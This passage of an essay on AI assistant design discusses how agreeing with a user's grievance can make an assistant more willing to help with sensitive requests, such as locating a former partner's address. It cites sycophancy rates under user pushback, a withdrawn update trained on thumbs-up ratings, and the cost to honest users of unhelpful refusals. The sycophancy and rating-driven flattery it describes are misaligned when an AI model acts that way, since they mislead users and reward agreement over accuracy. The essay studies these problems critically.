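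An assistant that has agreed with a user's grievance should still use what the user says to judge each request. A tenancy agreement or a court form is a good reason to help, whether or not the assistant has agreed that the landlord is dishonest.

Even so, some honest people would lose help. In the invented figures, 7 fewer requests in 100 would succeed without the licensing effect. If 78% of the people asking had a legitimate purpose and agreement affected everyone equally, between five and six of those seven requests would come from honest people. But the licensing effect helps them unfairly, because it favors people whose stories the assistant happened to endorse over others with the same need and evidence. If most of them should get the address, the assistant should be more willing to give it to everyone who offers those reasons.

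What the assistant offers instead also matters. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional, so telling them to talk to a lawyer is of little use. If Mara is one of them, the assistant should explain how to file a small claim, what it costs and where she might get free legal help.

Another drawback is that people prefer chatbots that agree with them, according to the summary of the *Science* experiments in Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). In the experiments that PsyPost describes, people tended to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Mara might therefore think that an even-handed assistant had taken her partner's side, and switch to a competitor that agrees with her.

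She might also argue until the assistant gives in. Users pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations Anthropic studied, against an average of 15% in other areas. Across all guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of disputes people argue about, but the difference suggests that a careful first reply isn't enough.

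Developers can reduce this drawback by keeping the warmth, since validation seems to account for much of the enjoyment. They can't remove it entirely, because some users want a verdict and will notice that they didn't get one. A developer that trains on users' ratings would then penalize the behavior it wanted, as OpenAI did with the thumbs-up signal in its withdrawn update. It would need to give careful replies some credit whether or not the user liked them.

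The last objection is that an assistant can seem two-faced if it sympathizes with Mara for ten messages and turns cautious as soon as she asks for something. This objection would be fair if the assistant had told her she did nothing wrong, then raised doubts only when she asked for the address. Consistency training could make this worse, because a model trained to answer as if it had never taken her side might seem to have forgotten that it did.

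The best protection is for the assistant to be careful from the start about what it agrees with. An assistant that said "if he emptied the account, he owes you that money" has nothing to take back when it refuses to find his address. If it has already said too much, it should correct itself as soon as it notices, ideally while helping with something like the demand letter. It could say, "I've only heard your side, so I'll write this as your claim rather than as a proven fact." Mara would then learn the limits of its knowledge while it was helping her, and would have less reason to take them as an excuse later.
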